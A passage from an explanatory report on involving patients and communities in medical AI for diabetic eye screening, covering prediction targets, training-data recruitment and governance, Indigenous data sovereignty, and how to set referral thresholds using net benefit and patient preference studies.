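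Neither study shows that participation leads to a better prediction target. Researchers chose both replacements, and neither paper describes patients or community members helping with the choice. Patients in the knee study reported their pain scores, but filling in a questionnaire did not give them a say in what the model predicted. The studies share two authors, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, and both compared an accepted measure with another measure of the same patients' health. This required access to data and statistical skill, but not a community panel.

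Supporters of engagement can answer that a panel might have raised the problem years earlier. Someone who has put off seeing a doctor because of the bus fare would know from experience why low spending is a poor sign of good health. This is plausible, and consulting a panel would cost less than an investigation after the product had reached hospitals across the country. But a panel might also choose badly, preferring an outcome that the records don't contain, as happened in AI-Multiply, or one that matters mainly to its own members. Researchers could test whether panels improve the choice by giving several teams the same records and the same aim, having community representatives share the decision in some of them, and comparing the resulting models on measures of health fixed in advance.

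Some methods help a mixed group think about targets. *Enhancing AI-Based Clinical Interventions through Community-Based System Dynamics*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes workshops in which participants draw diagrams of how causes of poor health reinforce one another. A diagram linking poor access to fewer visits, and fewer visits to lower bills, would have exposed the flaw in using cost as the target. The 25 participants identified mistrust, bias among health workers and burnout as causes of unequal care. Despite the method's name, all of them were clinicians, and the preliminary results don't include a model built from the diagrams.

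### A heart failure tool redesigned by patients

Patients had more influence over a tool's purpose in a European project on heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood. The project is developing software to predict cardiovascular risk, which could help doctors decide whether someone in an emergency department can safely go home. For *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) invited 11 people with heart failure to redesign the software. The participants took an online course and attended a webinar on AI, then met for five sessions over two days. They worked in two groups and finished by designing their ideal tool.

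Both groups wanted the tool to serve patients directly, not only doctors. They wanted it to take account of a person's whole life as well as the measurements from an emergency visit, and to describe risk in plain words, with clear next steps, instead of giving a number. Patients would choose how much explanation they saw. Because the tool predicted patients' own risk of death, the participants added safeguards against distress. They also wanted the tool to give no prediction when it could not make a reliable one.

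These changes are substantial, but they affect the user, the inputs and the presentation more than the event the model predicts. The groups' agreement suggests that the ideas did not come from one forceful person. However, both groups had taken the same course and done activities based on the same principles for trustworthy AI, which may have steered them towards similar answers.

The workshop produced designs that, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues write, "will now feed back" into the project. It did not test whether a model with the broader inputs would be more accurate, whether it would work equally well for different groups, or whether patients would make better decisions with words than with a number. Some of the requests could even widen gaps between groups. If the model is least reliable for people who are rare in its training data, a tool that withholds unreliable predictions will leave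 those people without an answer most often. The researchers also conclude that a purely technical process would miss such designs, but they did not give the same task to a technical team for comparison.

Patients' wishes may also get lost between a workshop and the finished software. In AI4HF, a European project on AI for heart failure, patients wanted more than another calculator of their chance of hospitalisation or death, according to a 2025 update on the research news service AlphaGalileo. They asked for advice on symptoms such as breathlessness and help finding the best treatment plan. By the third round of meetings, the project had involved more than 200 people, and patients and clinicians were commenting on a first version of a "risk prediction tool", particularly its visual design, according to a page from the European Society of Cardiology. The page has no information on whether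 the developers had taken up the earlier requests.

In *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Heaney-Huls and Dullabh (2026) interviewed researchers from 12 US government-funded projects. They found that what patients said in co-design sessions often did not match changes the team could make, and that teams lacked the staff to work through the feedback. One remedy is to write patients' requests down as specifications. In *Integrating participatory research and literature review* (2025), engineers and digital health experts combined published research with a workshop of patient representatives, clinicians, and ethics and legal specialists to produce 25 requirements for AI in heart failure care. Patients can later check whether the developers met a written requirement, although the engineers still decide how to word it.

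### Three possible targets for eye screening

An eye-screening project could train its model to detect any retinopathy, detect disease that needs treatment, or predict vision loss. Each target requires different records, and some patients are more likely than others to be missing from each set.

| Target | Source of the answer | Who has an answer on record | Main risk to equity |
|---|---|---|---|
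| Any retinopathy | Graders' reading of the photographs | Everyone with gradable photographs | Unnecessary journeys for people with mild disease |
| Disease needing treatment | A specialist's decision, or a record of treatment | People who reached a specialist | Poor access looks like good health |
| Likely loss of sight | Eye tests years later | People who stayed in follow-up | The effects of care look like the effects of disease |

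Any retinopathy is the easiest target for a model to learn, because the evidence is in the photograph and the label doesn't depend on whether the patient later sees a specialist. The label still depends on the graders, who may be less sure about more pigmented retinas. The main drawback of this target is that referring everyone with mild disease would fill specialist clinics and cost many patients a day's wages for a visit that led to no treatment. IDx-DR's narrower target is a compromise that avoids most of these visits.

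Predicting disease that needs treatment is closer to the purpose of screening, but a definition based on treatment records can miss disease in patients with less access to care. Suppose 100 referred people in each of two groups need treatment, and everyone who sees the eye doctor gets it. If 90% attend in the first group but only 50% in the second, the records will show 90 people treated in the first and 50 in the second. A team that counts everyone else as healthy repeats the mistake of the cost algorithm. If the photographs differ between the groups, for instance in pigmentation, the model can learn to give lower scores to the group with worse access.

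Leaving out the people who never saw a specialist doesn't solve the problem. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery, using only patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. They measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Untested patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers used serious heart problems within 30 days as a rough substitute. In this group the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which means they tended to rank safer patients as riskier.

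This reversal can happen when the input doesn't show part of the disease. A patient with a normal heart tracing usually has the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore signal hidden disease, and the model learns to treat it as a warning. Models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on the tracing avoided the reversal and scored between 0.680 and 0.709.

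The study did not examine race or eyes, but the same problem could arise in eye screening. The IDx-DR trial showed that photographs can miss swelling at the centre of the retina. If people with clear photographs see a specialist only when their vision is blurred, a model trained on specialists' decisions could learn to associate clear photographs with disease. Specialists' judgements would be safer to train on if they came from examining a random sample of everyone screened.

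Loss of sight is probably what patients care about most, but it is the hardest of the three to use because it takes years to observe and reflects the care people received as well as their disease. A patient with severe retinopathy who gets prompt laser treatment may keep good vision, so a model could learn that severe disease is fairly harmless. A patient with milder disease who can't reach a clinic may go blind. If someone records that outcome, the patient would count as high risk, which could direct help to people with poor access. How fast the disease advances also matters when setting the threshold and the screening interval, because it affects how soon each person should come back.

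Retinopathy can become serious before a person notices anything, and screening exists to find it at that stage, so asking patients about their sight, as researchers asked about pain in the knee study, would not fill the gap. Patients' reports are more useful for deciding which losses matter, such as being unable to drive, read or work, and for judging afterwards whether the programme prevented them.

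To help choose between targets, a project could follow Obermeyer and colleagues and train one model for each target on the same past patients. If the clinic has room for 100 appointments, the team can list the 100 people each model would select and compare the lists by age, ethnicity and income. Ophthalmologists can judge who on each list needed treatment, and community representatives can say which omissions they would not accept, without having to follow the mathematics. The comparison would leave out anyone who had never had a photograph taken, so the team would also need to examine some of those people.

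## Collecting data with communities and deciding who controls them

After choosing a target, a team needs photographs and records to train on. Engagement is supposed to make people more willing to share them, so that the dataset resembles the people the system will serve. *Training data tell us a lot* argues that developers cannot expect a health tool to work well for groups who barely appear in its training data, and the knee study's retraining test gives that claim some support.

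### Where a dataset loses people

People who distrust a project are unlikely to reply to its invitation. Recruiters have to reach those who are willing and offer them acceptable terms of consent. Staff then have to record which groups participants belong to, experts have to grade everyone's images equally well, and researchers need to see the grades and group labels together. A failure at any of these steps can undo good work at the others.

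Setting a recruitment goal doesn't ensure that a study meets it. A US network that studies rare and atypical forms of diabetes wanted 16.5% of its participants to be Hispanic and 15.5% to be African American. According to *Enrollment of underrepresented racial and ethnic groups*, 8.4% of the people who completed the first questionnaire were Hispanic and 7.2% were African American. Among those eligible for the third stage, only 4.2% were Hispanic.

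In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) looked for such losses in a Spanish project on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals running the studies were there, and one study took its data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be richer. The teams also had to shorten some protocols that were too demanding for participants.

Forms can also leave people out. In the project's study of hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. When the team added one, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. A community representative who ran a household could probably have spotted that gap before the study began.

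### Gaps in public eye images

Public retinal images leave out nearly half of the world's population. Jacoba, Celi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bias and Non-Diversity of Big Data in Artificial Intelligence* that this gap could widen health inequality. Even very large collections can lack diversity. UK Biobank, a British research database, holds retinal photographs of more than 68,000 people. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) included the 44,320 whose photographs were good enough for the study, and 92% of them described themselves as white.

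Other diabetes data have similar problems. *Glucose-ML* (2025) brings together ten blood glucose datasets, and only four report race or ethnicity. In two of those four, 87% and 89% of participants are white. A third dataset, AI-READI, has a much more even mix.

### How AI-READI recruits

AI-READI is a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to build a shared dataset on type 2 diabetes for AI research. It plans to enrol 4,000 people aged 40 or over, with and without diabetes, in Alabama, California and Washington state. The data include retinal photographs and scans, heart tracings, blood tests and questionnaires. Matthies, Edberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Manual of Procedures for the Generation of the AI-Ready and Exploratory Atlas*, describe how people join:

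1. Three university health systems list their patients aged 40 or over who had a medical visit between 2020 and 2025.
2. The project sends invitations in waves, first by letter and a week later by email. It adjusts each wave according to who has taken part so far.
3. People who are interested answer screening questions, including their race and ethnicity. They can give consent online or in person, and can ask for a phone call first.
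4. Each participant attends one visit of three to four hours, then spends ten days at home with a glucose sensor, an activity tracker and an air monitor.
5. Participants receive a $200 gift card after they return the devices.

The original design of the AI-READI dataset called for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white participants, of men and women, and of people at four stages of diabetes. Balancing groups is a different aim from representing the population, although FAIR Data Innovations Hub's *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (2025) describes the balance as a way to make the dataset "population-representative". A group that makes up 6% of a population would supply 240 people to a proportional sample of 4,000, but 1,000 to a sample split equally between four groups. The equal split provides more examples of the smaller group for training and testing a model, but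 researchers cannot read the whole population's disease rates directly from the data.

### How far enrolment met its aims

The table uses figures from the AI-READI Consortium's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024), which covers the first 1,067 participants. Two of them are missing from the counts by stage of diabetes.

| Group | Participants | Share | Share if equal |
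|---|---|---|---|
| White | 305 | 29% | 25% |
| Black | 291 | 27% | 25% |
| Asian | 247 | 23% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 224 | 21% | 25% |
| Women | 605 | 57% | 50% |
| Men | 462 | 43% | 50% |
| No diabetes | 380 | 36% | 25% |
| Prediabetes, or diabetes controlled by lifestyle | 234 | 22% | 25% |
| Diabetes treated with tablets or non-insulin injections | 311 | 29% | 25% |
| Diabetes treated with insulin | 140 | 13% | 25% |

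The project came closer to its aim for race and ethnicity than for disease severity. It had 140 people on insulin, the most severe of its four stages, which was about half the planned share. The consortium set aside 82 of them for checking and testing models, leaving 58 for training.

By December 2025 the dataset had grown to 2,280 participants, or 57% of the goal, according to the FAIR Data Innovations Hub. Recruitment was due to end in November 2026.

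A community advisory board of 11 people from the three sites helped to develop the protocol. Recruiters could see from health records who had joined and invite more people from groups with too few participants, which gave them a more direct way than the board had to produce the even racial mix. The project had no comparison site without a board, so its numbers are better evidence for recruiting in waves than for engagement.

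The aims have also shifted. The 2026 manual sets a goal of roughly equal numbers of participants by stage of diabetes, site and sex, but for race it states only that the study "will encourage enrollment of several race/ethnicities". The word "Equitable" in the project's full name has become "Exploratory".

Some people could not have joined even if they trusted the project. Participants must speak and read English, which would have excluded at least six of the 22 people in the Tower Hamlets workshops. The Hispanic and Asian participants therefore represent only the English speakers in those groups. People who had not visited one of the three health systems since 2020 could not be recruited either, and their retinopathy may be the most likely to go unnoticed. Most appointments fall within working hours, so some participants may lose wages that offset much of the $200.

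### When the group labels are missing

The public version of the AI-READI dataset does not include participants' sex, race or ethnicity. *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2* (2026), which describes software built around the data, notes that even the sex field in the image files contains a placeholder. *SSM-CGM* (2025), which also used the dataset, attributes the omission to the risks of stigma and of participants being identified.

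The consortium publishes totals for each group, so developers know that the dataset includes a mix of groups. But to compare a model's accuracy between groups, they would need the controlled-access version, which requires a usage agreement, according to UW Medicine's *Flagship AI-ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study*.

Even with the labels, the 2024 release would allow only a rough check. Its test set has 40 people from each racial or ethnic group. About 30% of people with diabetes have retinopathy, and a quarter of the test set has no diabetes, so each group probably includes fewer than 12 people with the disease. Missing one case out of 12 would lower a model's sensitivity for that group by 8 percentage points.

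Withholding the labels protects individual participants but makes it harder to find out whether a model performs poorly for their groups. Community representatives are well placed to weigh those risks, since their communities would bear both.

### Why ethnicity is a poor stand-in for biology

Developers often use ethnicity as a rough guide to how eyes differ. Rajesh and colleagues tested how well it works for retinal colour. Their software discards poor photographs, masks out the blood vessels and optic nerve, and averages the colour of what remains, ignoring brightness. It converts the result into a retinal pigment score, which is higher for more pigmented retinas.

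Two photographs of the same eye gave similar scores. In UK Biobank, the score was linked to 20 places in the genome, 17 of which earlier research had tied to skin, hair or eye colour. This is good evidence that the score measures pigmentation.

Average scores differed clearly between ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped widely. When Rajesh and colleagues divided the range of scores into fifths, every ethnic group in UK Biobank appeared in every fifth, except that no Chinese participants were in the palest fifth. The team also scored photographs from three other countries.

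| Dataset | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, 92% white | −1 | −10 to 10 |
| Indigenous Australians | 28 | 19 to 35 |
| China | 30 | 22 to 35 |
| Tanzania | 40 | 36 to 45 |

The Indigenous Australian and Chinese datasets have nearly the same range of pigment, although the people in them have very different histories and health services. Differences between cameras may explain some of the variation between datasets, but not the overlap within UK Biobank.

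A team that wants its model to work on retinas of every colour should therefore measure colour directly. It could score the first few hundred photographs, then look for more people at whichever end of the colour range has too few. Because the score needs only a photograph, researchers can also apply it to the many public datasets that don't record ethnicity.

Records should still include ethnicity because it can affect whether people get appointments, how doctors treat them and whether they trust the clinic. A pigment score doesn't measure any of that, or how fast the disease advances. It also can't describe people whose photographs are too poor to score, a problem that excluded about a third of participants from the UK Biobank analysis. Recruiters need to aim for a wide range of retinal colour and, separately, for people whose circumstances make care hard to reach. Community representatives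 can help mainly with reaching those people.

### Who grades the images

Professional readers usually supply the grades used to train or test a model. The maker of IDx-DR took the majority vote of three readers, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* also compares its product with the judgement of several experts at a reading centre. Arias-Duart and colleagues advise against letting a single professional label clinical data, because the model can learn one person's habits or one hospital's customs as if they were correct.

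Taking a majority vote among readers corrects some mistakes, but the resulting reference standard can still be less accurate for some patients than for others. Suppose each of three readers grades 90% of images correctly in one group of patients and 75% in another, where the disease is harder to see. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right for 97% of the first group and 84% of the second. A model that copied the majority perfectly would score 100% in both groups, although 3% of its answers would be wrong in the first and 16% in the second. If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, voting helps even less.

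Better images can help more than votes from more graders. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a trial of eye-screening software that works with a cheaper, handheld camera. The reading centre graded the same 626 people from wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the central retina, so it could find disease that the handheld camera might miss. Teams could also publish how often graders disagreed in each group, which would show where the reference standard is weakest.

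Patients can say how cautious a diagnostic standard should be, even if they can't judge whether a red dot in an image is a bulging blood vessel. When one of three readers sees disease, a majority rule counts the patient as healthy, while a more cautious rule would count them as ill or call in a fourth reader. The choice depends partly on how people weigh a missed case against an unnecessary trip.

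Patients may also know about causes that researchers have overlooked. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (Martens, Bakunda and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on predicting death in which a patient adviser pointed out that the model's accuracy could depend on whether people took their prescribed medicines, a possibility the researchers had not considered.

### Who decides how others use the data

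Most projects ask each person for consent and then make the later decisions themselves. Participants can leave AI-READI at any time, for example, but the project keeps any of their data it has already shared or used.

In a data trust, a body looks after data on behalf of the people they describe. The data trust advisory board at INSIGHT, a British hub for eye images and records, includes patients and members of the public and advises on requests to use the data. Members can question a company's plans in a way that individual patients can't, but an advisory role is weaker than a right to refuse requests.

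Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous nations to govern the collection, ownership and use of their own data. In the United States, it rests on the legal status of tribes as sovereign nations, which gives them rights that other racial and ethnic groups don't have. *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People* describes how this works in a drug prevention trial with the Cherokee Nation. The Nation's ethics board approved the protocol and reviews every presentation and paper before release. Emory University, the Nation's research partner, must ask permission to see the data.

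AI-READI shows why this matters for eye disease. Among US adults, American Indians and Alaska Natives have the highest rates of diabetes, according to *Glucose-ML*. Yet AI-READI's 2024 release sorts all 1,067 participants into four racial and ethnic groups, none of which is for American Indians or Alaska Natives. The Native BioData Consortium, a tribal research non-profit, is a member of AI-READI. The project's *American Indian Engagement* also sets out a plan to work with the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe, which could change the protocol and would keep authority over its data. These planned arrangements would give a community far more power than the 11-person board has.

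Many Native people live in cities, outside any tribe's jurisdiction. Participants in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* suggested that urban Native organisations or community boards could oversee research there. They also wanted datasets to be labelled with their origin, because repeated sharing separates data from the people who supplied them.

Working with communities can take months of preparation. *Co-Defining Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Priorities for First Nations People* (Lovo, 2026) describes a one-day gathering in Winnipeg that followed about 12 months of visits and meetings with First Nations leaders, Elders, health workers and community members in the Canadian province of Manitoba. At five roundtables, about 70 people from several First Nations and from disability and health organisations discussed disability, primary care, digital access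 and the ethical use of AI.

Participants wanted AI to operate under First Nations authority, with rules specific to each Nation, and to support human care without replacing it. They also raised more basic problems, including a lack of transport and areas with no internet connection. A screening programme that sent photographs from a remote clinic to an online service would face both.

The organisers made no recordings and collected no personal characteristics. Facilitators summarised each table's discussion, and participants checked the notes from the closing session. These choices gave participants some control over what was shared outside the gathering, but readers can't tell whether Elders and the staff of organisations wanted different things. The gathering set priorities and didn't build a dataset, so it can't show whether First Nations control leads to better data.

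### Does community control slow research?

Researchers may worry that community control will delay their work and leave them with less data, and it does cause delay. ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025) describes a data repository whose team spent months working with tribal nations' lawyers to fit its rules to tribal and institutional law. Manitoba's year of meetings came before a single day of discussion.

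Even without tribal review, AI-Multiply's researchers faced waits for ordinary health records that can run to years. Where tribal review is needed, teams can start it alongside other approvals and agree on standard terms that later projects can reuse.

The worry about size is harder to answer. If a nation refuses, the dataset will be smaller and may represent its people badly, and a model trained on it could serve them worse. But collecting data without agreement may also fail, because people who remember past misuse of their data may stay away. *Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* cites such misuse of American Indian and Alaska Native data as a reason for close oversight. None of these projects compared the size or make-up of a dataset with and without community control, so the net effect is unknown.

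Some technical designs reduce the conflict. The repository described in the ASU News article is federated, so tribal nations can keep their data in their own systems and still connect them with others. In principle, a developer could send a model to each site for training and collect only the results. A nation could then contribute to an eye-screening model without handing over its photographs, although it would still have to trust the developer about the model's purpose.

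For national datasets, *Five recommendations for using large-scale publicly available data to advance health* proposes that funders set up bodies of tribal representatives and experts to oversee design, storage and sharing. Including representatives may not be enough to satisfy communities. *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science* reports that when the NIH convened a similar advisory group for a large genetics programme in 2019, critics thought it fell short of proper consultation.

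### How to report who was included

Readers of a paper about a model often can't tell whether anyone outside the team influenced the data. Two checklists could help: TRIPOD+AI, which lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI, which helps others judge the model's quality. TRIPOD+AI already has an item on patient and public involvement, but Martens and colleagues argue that a single item leaves out much of what caregivers, families and community boards do. They suggest reporting each kind of involvement beside the decision it affected. The last column applies their three examples to a hypothetical eye-screening model.

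| Involvement | Part of TRIPOD+AI | What an eye-screening team could report |
|---|---|---|
| Community consultation | Background: the target population and known health inequalities | A local board warned that recruiting in clinics would miss people who never attend, so the team also recruited through food banks |
| Patient partners | Outcome: how the team defined and assessed it | Patients objected to using treatment records as the target, and the team switched to graded photographs |
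| Setting research priorities | Usability: how the model would work in practice | Patients and nurses ranked same-day results above a more detailed report |

In PROBAST+AI, Martens and colleagues would use community consultation to examine the choice of participants and data sources. A community board might know, for instance, that a clinic's records omit people without a fixed address. Patient partners would help check whether staff measured the model's inputs the same way for everyone.

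Martens and colleagues made their proposal in a commentary, using examples of models that predict the course of an illness. They did not test whether fuller reporting changes how teams behave, and a team could fill in every item after a token consultation. The entries are most useful when they name a specific change that outsiders can check against the protocol and the data, rather than saying only that an advisory board "contributed".

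## Setting the threshold at which the AI refers a patient

Once a model is trained, someone has to set its threshold, which means weighing missed cases against false referrals.

### Why data alone cannot supply a threshold

Suppose people would accept up to nine extra false referrals to find one more case. If a clinic refers ten patients who each have a 10% chance of disease, it expects to find one case and make nine false referrals, which is the most people would accept. The clinic should therefore refer everyone whose chance is above 10% and nobody whose chance is below it. If people would accept up to R extra false referrals for one more case, the threshold probability is 1/(1 + R). An R of 4 gives 20%, and an R of 39 gives 2.5%.

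A statistician can estimate a patient's chance of disease from data, but not R, because R depends on how bad people think each kind of error is. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, illustrate this with a model that predicts ovarian cancer. They estimate that 95% of patients with an undetected cancer die or become seriously ill, compared with 15% of those with a detected cancer and 5% of those who have unnecessary surgery. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the risk of these outcomes by 80 percentage points and an unnecessary operation raises it by 5, so R is 16 and the threshold is about 6%. At that threshold the model finds 98% of cancers and clears 61% of the women without cancer. A threshold of 31% produces the fewest total errors, but it finds only 88% of cancers, and choosing it would mean treating a missed cancer as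 no worse than an unnecessary operation.

R also depends on the health service. Wynants and colleagues point out that a false positive does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are right, but many models are overconfident or underconfident. Some eye-screening products give a score on their own scale instead of a probability. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a paper on emergency triage, describes an alternative. Clinicians first state how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. An automatic search through a modest sample of locally reviewed cases then finds the cut-off that best fits their answer, and this cut-off can differ between models even when the answer is the same.

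This procedure separates the value judgement from the technical work, so community representatives and ophthalmologists could agree on R without choosing the cut-off themselves.

### Comparing two settings by net benefit

Net benefit puts cases found and false referrals on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the measure, which one can write as:

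Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (people with the disease whom the system refers), FP is the number of false referrals, n is the number of people screened and p is the threshold probability. When p is 1/(1 + R), the term p/(1 − p) equals 1/R, so R false referrals cancel out one case found. Vickers and colleagues compare this term to the exchange rate between two currencies. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 people screened with no false referrals.

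In a hypothetical example, a programme screens 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have retinopathy that warrants referral. It can run its software at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 97% | +10 points |
| Specificity | 91% | 80% | −11 points |
| Cases found | 870 | 970 | +100 |
| False referrals | 810 | 1,800 | +990 |
| All referrals | 1,680 | 2,770 | +1,090 |

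Setting B costs 9.9 false referrals for each extra case. Whether that is a good bargain depends on R.

| R | Threshold probability | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.071 | 0.061 | A |
| 9.9 | 9.2% | 0.079 | 0.079 | Neither |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.083 | 0.088 | B |

Vickers and colleagues also compare any test with treating everyone as positive. Here that policy would find the last 30 cases but make 7,200 more false referrals, or 240 for each of those cases, so it is better than setting B only if R is above 240.

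A panel doesn't have to agree on an exact number. If its members' answers range from 12 to 30, setting B is better under every answer. They need to argue further only if some answers are above 9.9 and others are below it.

Researchers often choose the threshold with a statistical rule instead. A common one is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Setting A scores 0.78 and setting B 0.77, so the rule would select A. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. In this example, the first is 10 cases and the second is 90 false referrals, so using the index amounts to setting R at 9. If only 1% of the people screened had the disease, it would amount to setting R at 99, even though people's values were the same.

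Finding a case helps only if the patient sees a doctor. If half of those referred attend, 435 people with the disease reach care under setting A and 485 under setting B, so the 100 extra cases become 50. Another 495 people without the disease attend under setting B. If the clinic is full, lowering the threshold could even reduce the number of people with the disease it sees. A clinic that has room only for the 840 people who would attend under setting A, and sees people in random order, would see about 294 people with the disease under setting B, down from 435. A programme that lowers its threshold therefore needs more appointments, or a way to put the most serious cases first.

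### How many false alarms people say they would accept

In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) tried to measure R for CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for cancer and polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). A false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Participants were told that colonoscopy tears the bowel in about 1 in 500 people.

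Boone and colleagues recruited 75 patients over 55 and 50 professionals, including surgeons, nurses and radiographers. Participants chose repeatedly between a standard scan and an imaginary enhanced one. The enhanced scan's sensitivity was always 10 percentage points higher, but its specificity varied between questions and was sometimes very low. The researchers recorded the largest fall in specificity that each person would accept, and report the medians for the 122 people whose answers they analysed.

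| Extra false positives accepted for | Patients | Professionals | Both groups, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| One more polyp | 22 | 6 | 6 |

An R of 2,250 gives a threshold probability of about 0.04%, and an R of 6 gives 14%. The polyp figures are probably a little high because they apply the fall in specificity to everyone screened, including the quarter who have polyps and so cannot be false positives. Excluding that quarter lowers the combined figure from 6 to 4.5.

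The patients' figure for cancer is imprecise because 4,250 was the highest number on offer, and 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis preferred the enhanced scan however many false positives it produced. Taken literally, an R of 4,250 would make the scan pointless. On the study's assumptions, about 1 in 3,160 people with a clear standard scan still has cancer. That risk is above the patients' threshold of 1 in 4,251, so everyone should go straight to colonoscopy. The 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would also tear about eight bowels. Patients might well answer differently if they saw the choice in those terms.

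Framing changed some answers. When participants accepted even the worst specificity, the software showed them extra slides that stressed the harms. About a third of those who had accepted it for detecting cancer then set a limit. Boone and colleagues acknowledge that answers to a hypothetical question may also differ from what people do when they receive a real invitation to a colonoscopy.

None of this removes the difference between patients and professionals. Patients accepted more than three times as many false positives for each cancer as professionals did, and would have paid more for a better scan despite having lower incomes. Doctors who set a threshold on patients' behalf could therefore set it too high for many of them.

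It is harder to settle whether patients' or professionals' answers should count more. Professionals know more about what follows a false positive, but patients experience it. Boone and colleagues leave the question open, though they in effect answer it by giving the two groups equal weight in their headline figure of 2,250. Wynants and colleagues hold that patients' views ultimately matter more. Vickers and colleagues describe the preference as the doctor's, often formed after a discussion with the patient.

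Patients also disagree among themselves. Those who refused to trade for cancer were older, had lower incomes and had left school earlier than the other patients. Boone and colleagues kept them in the analysis. Discarding their answers as irrational would have given more weight to better-off patients.

These numbers can't be carried over to eye screening. The same people gave answers for cancer and for polyps that differed several hundredfold, so the answers depend heavily on the disease. Missed retinopathy may be caught at the next screening, and a false referral means lost time and wages but carries no risk of a torn bowel. An eye-screening project would have to ask its own patients and show them what each answer would mean for the local clinic.

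### Preferences about AI in breast screening

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent experiment directly about AI. In it, 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 answered ten online questions. Each question offered two screening programmes that differed in the AI's role, accuracy and ownership, how well its training data represented women, how it used personal data, and how long results took.

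Participants fell into three groups. The largest (42%) disliked any arrangement in which AI did more than assist human readers. Another 40% cared most about accuracy. The other 18% objected strongly to ownership by an international company and worried about whether the training data represented all women. On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two human readers if their results came 10 days sooner. To accept AI working alone, they would want results 39 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is 14 days.

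The experiment cannot give a value for R. To make the questions easier, Pearce and colleagues described accuracy by comparison with radiologists, for instance as "more accurate than 85% of radiologists", so participants never weighed missed cancers against false alarms.

The results matter for thresholds mainly because they suggest that people may stay away from a system they don't trust. Among participants who had been to breast screening before, the researchers predicted that attendance would be 5.3% lower if AI replaced one reader than if it only assisted both. They predicted a fall of 21.9% if AI were introduced at its current accuracy rather than once it was more accurate than every radiologist. They used a 2019 estimate of current accuracy, so newer systems might meet less resistance. In the invented eye-screening example, a 5% fall in attendance would lose about 49 of the 970 cases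 that setting B finds, nearly half of the extra cases found by lowering the threshold.

These predictions come from stated choices, and Pearce and colleagues warn that real behaviour may differ. Only 16% of participants knew beforehand that about 500 of every 10,000 women screened are recalled and that about 60 of those have cancer, which is roughly seven false alarms for each cancer found. The survey also left out people who could not complete it because of language or other barriers.

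Two of the study's authors represent health consumers and helped with its concept and methods. Because opinion is so divided, Pearce and colleagues doubt that adding up individual preferences can settle policy. They point to a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, as a way to reach a shared decision. A jury on thresholds would also give people time to learn what a false positive is before they put a value on one.

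### England's two-yearly recall rule

A screening programme also sets a threshold when it decides how long someone can safely wait for the next appointment. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* (Scanlon, 2017) describes one such decision. The programme chose to accept an 11.3% risk, rather than a 6.2% risk, that a patient sent home for a year would develop proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, before the next visit.

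Since October 2023, England has invited people to eye screening every two years instead of every year if their last two screenings found no retinopathy. The rule involves no AI, but it shows how a single cut-off can affect groups differently. The UK National Screening Committee recommended it in 2016, mainly because an audit of nearly 350,000 patients had found that few such patients soon developed disease that needed a referral. The audit did not break down the effect by ethnicity or age.

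In *Two-year recall for people with no diabetic retinopathy*, Olvera-Barrios, Rudnicka and colleagues (2023) counted the cases that two-yearly screening would have found a year late among 82,782 people in north-east London who would have qualified for it. They could do this because all of these people had been due for yearly screening.

| Group | Delayed diagnoses per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Black | 1,904 |
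| South Asian | 1,276 |
| White | 844 |
| Under 45 | 1,504 |
| 45 to 54 | 1,178 |
| 55 to 64 | 987 |
| 65 and over | 1,248 |

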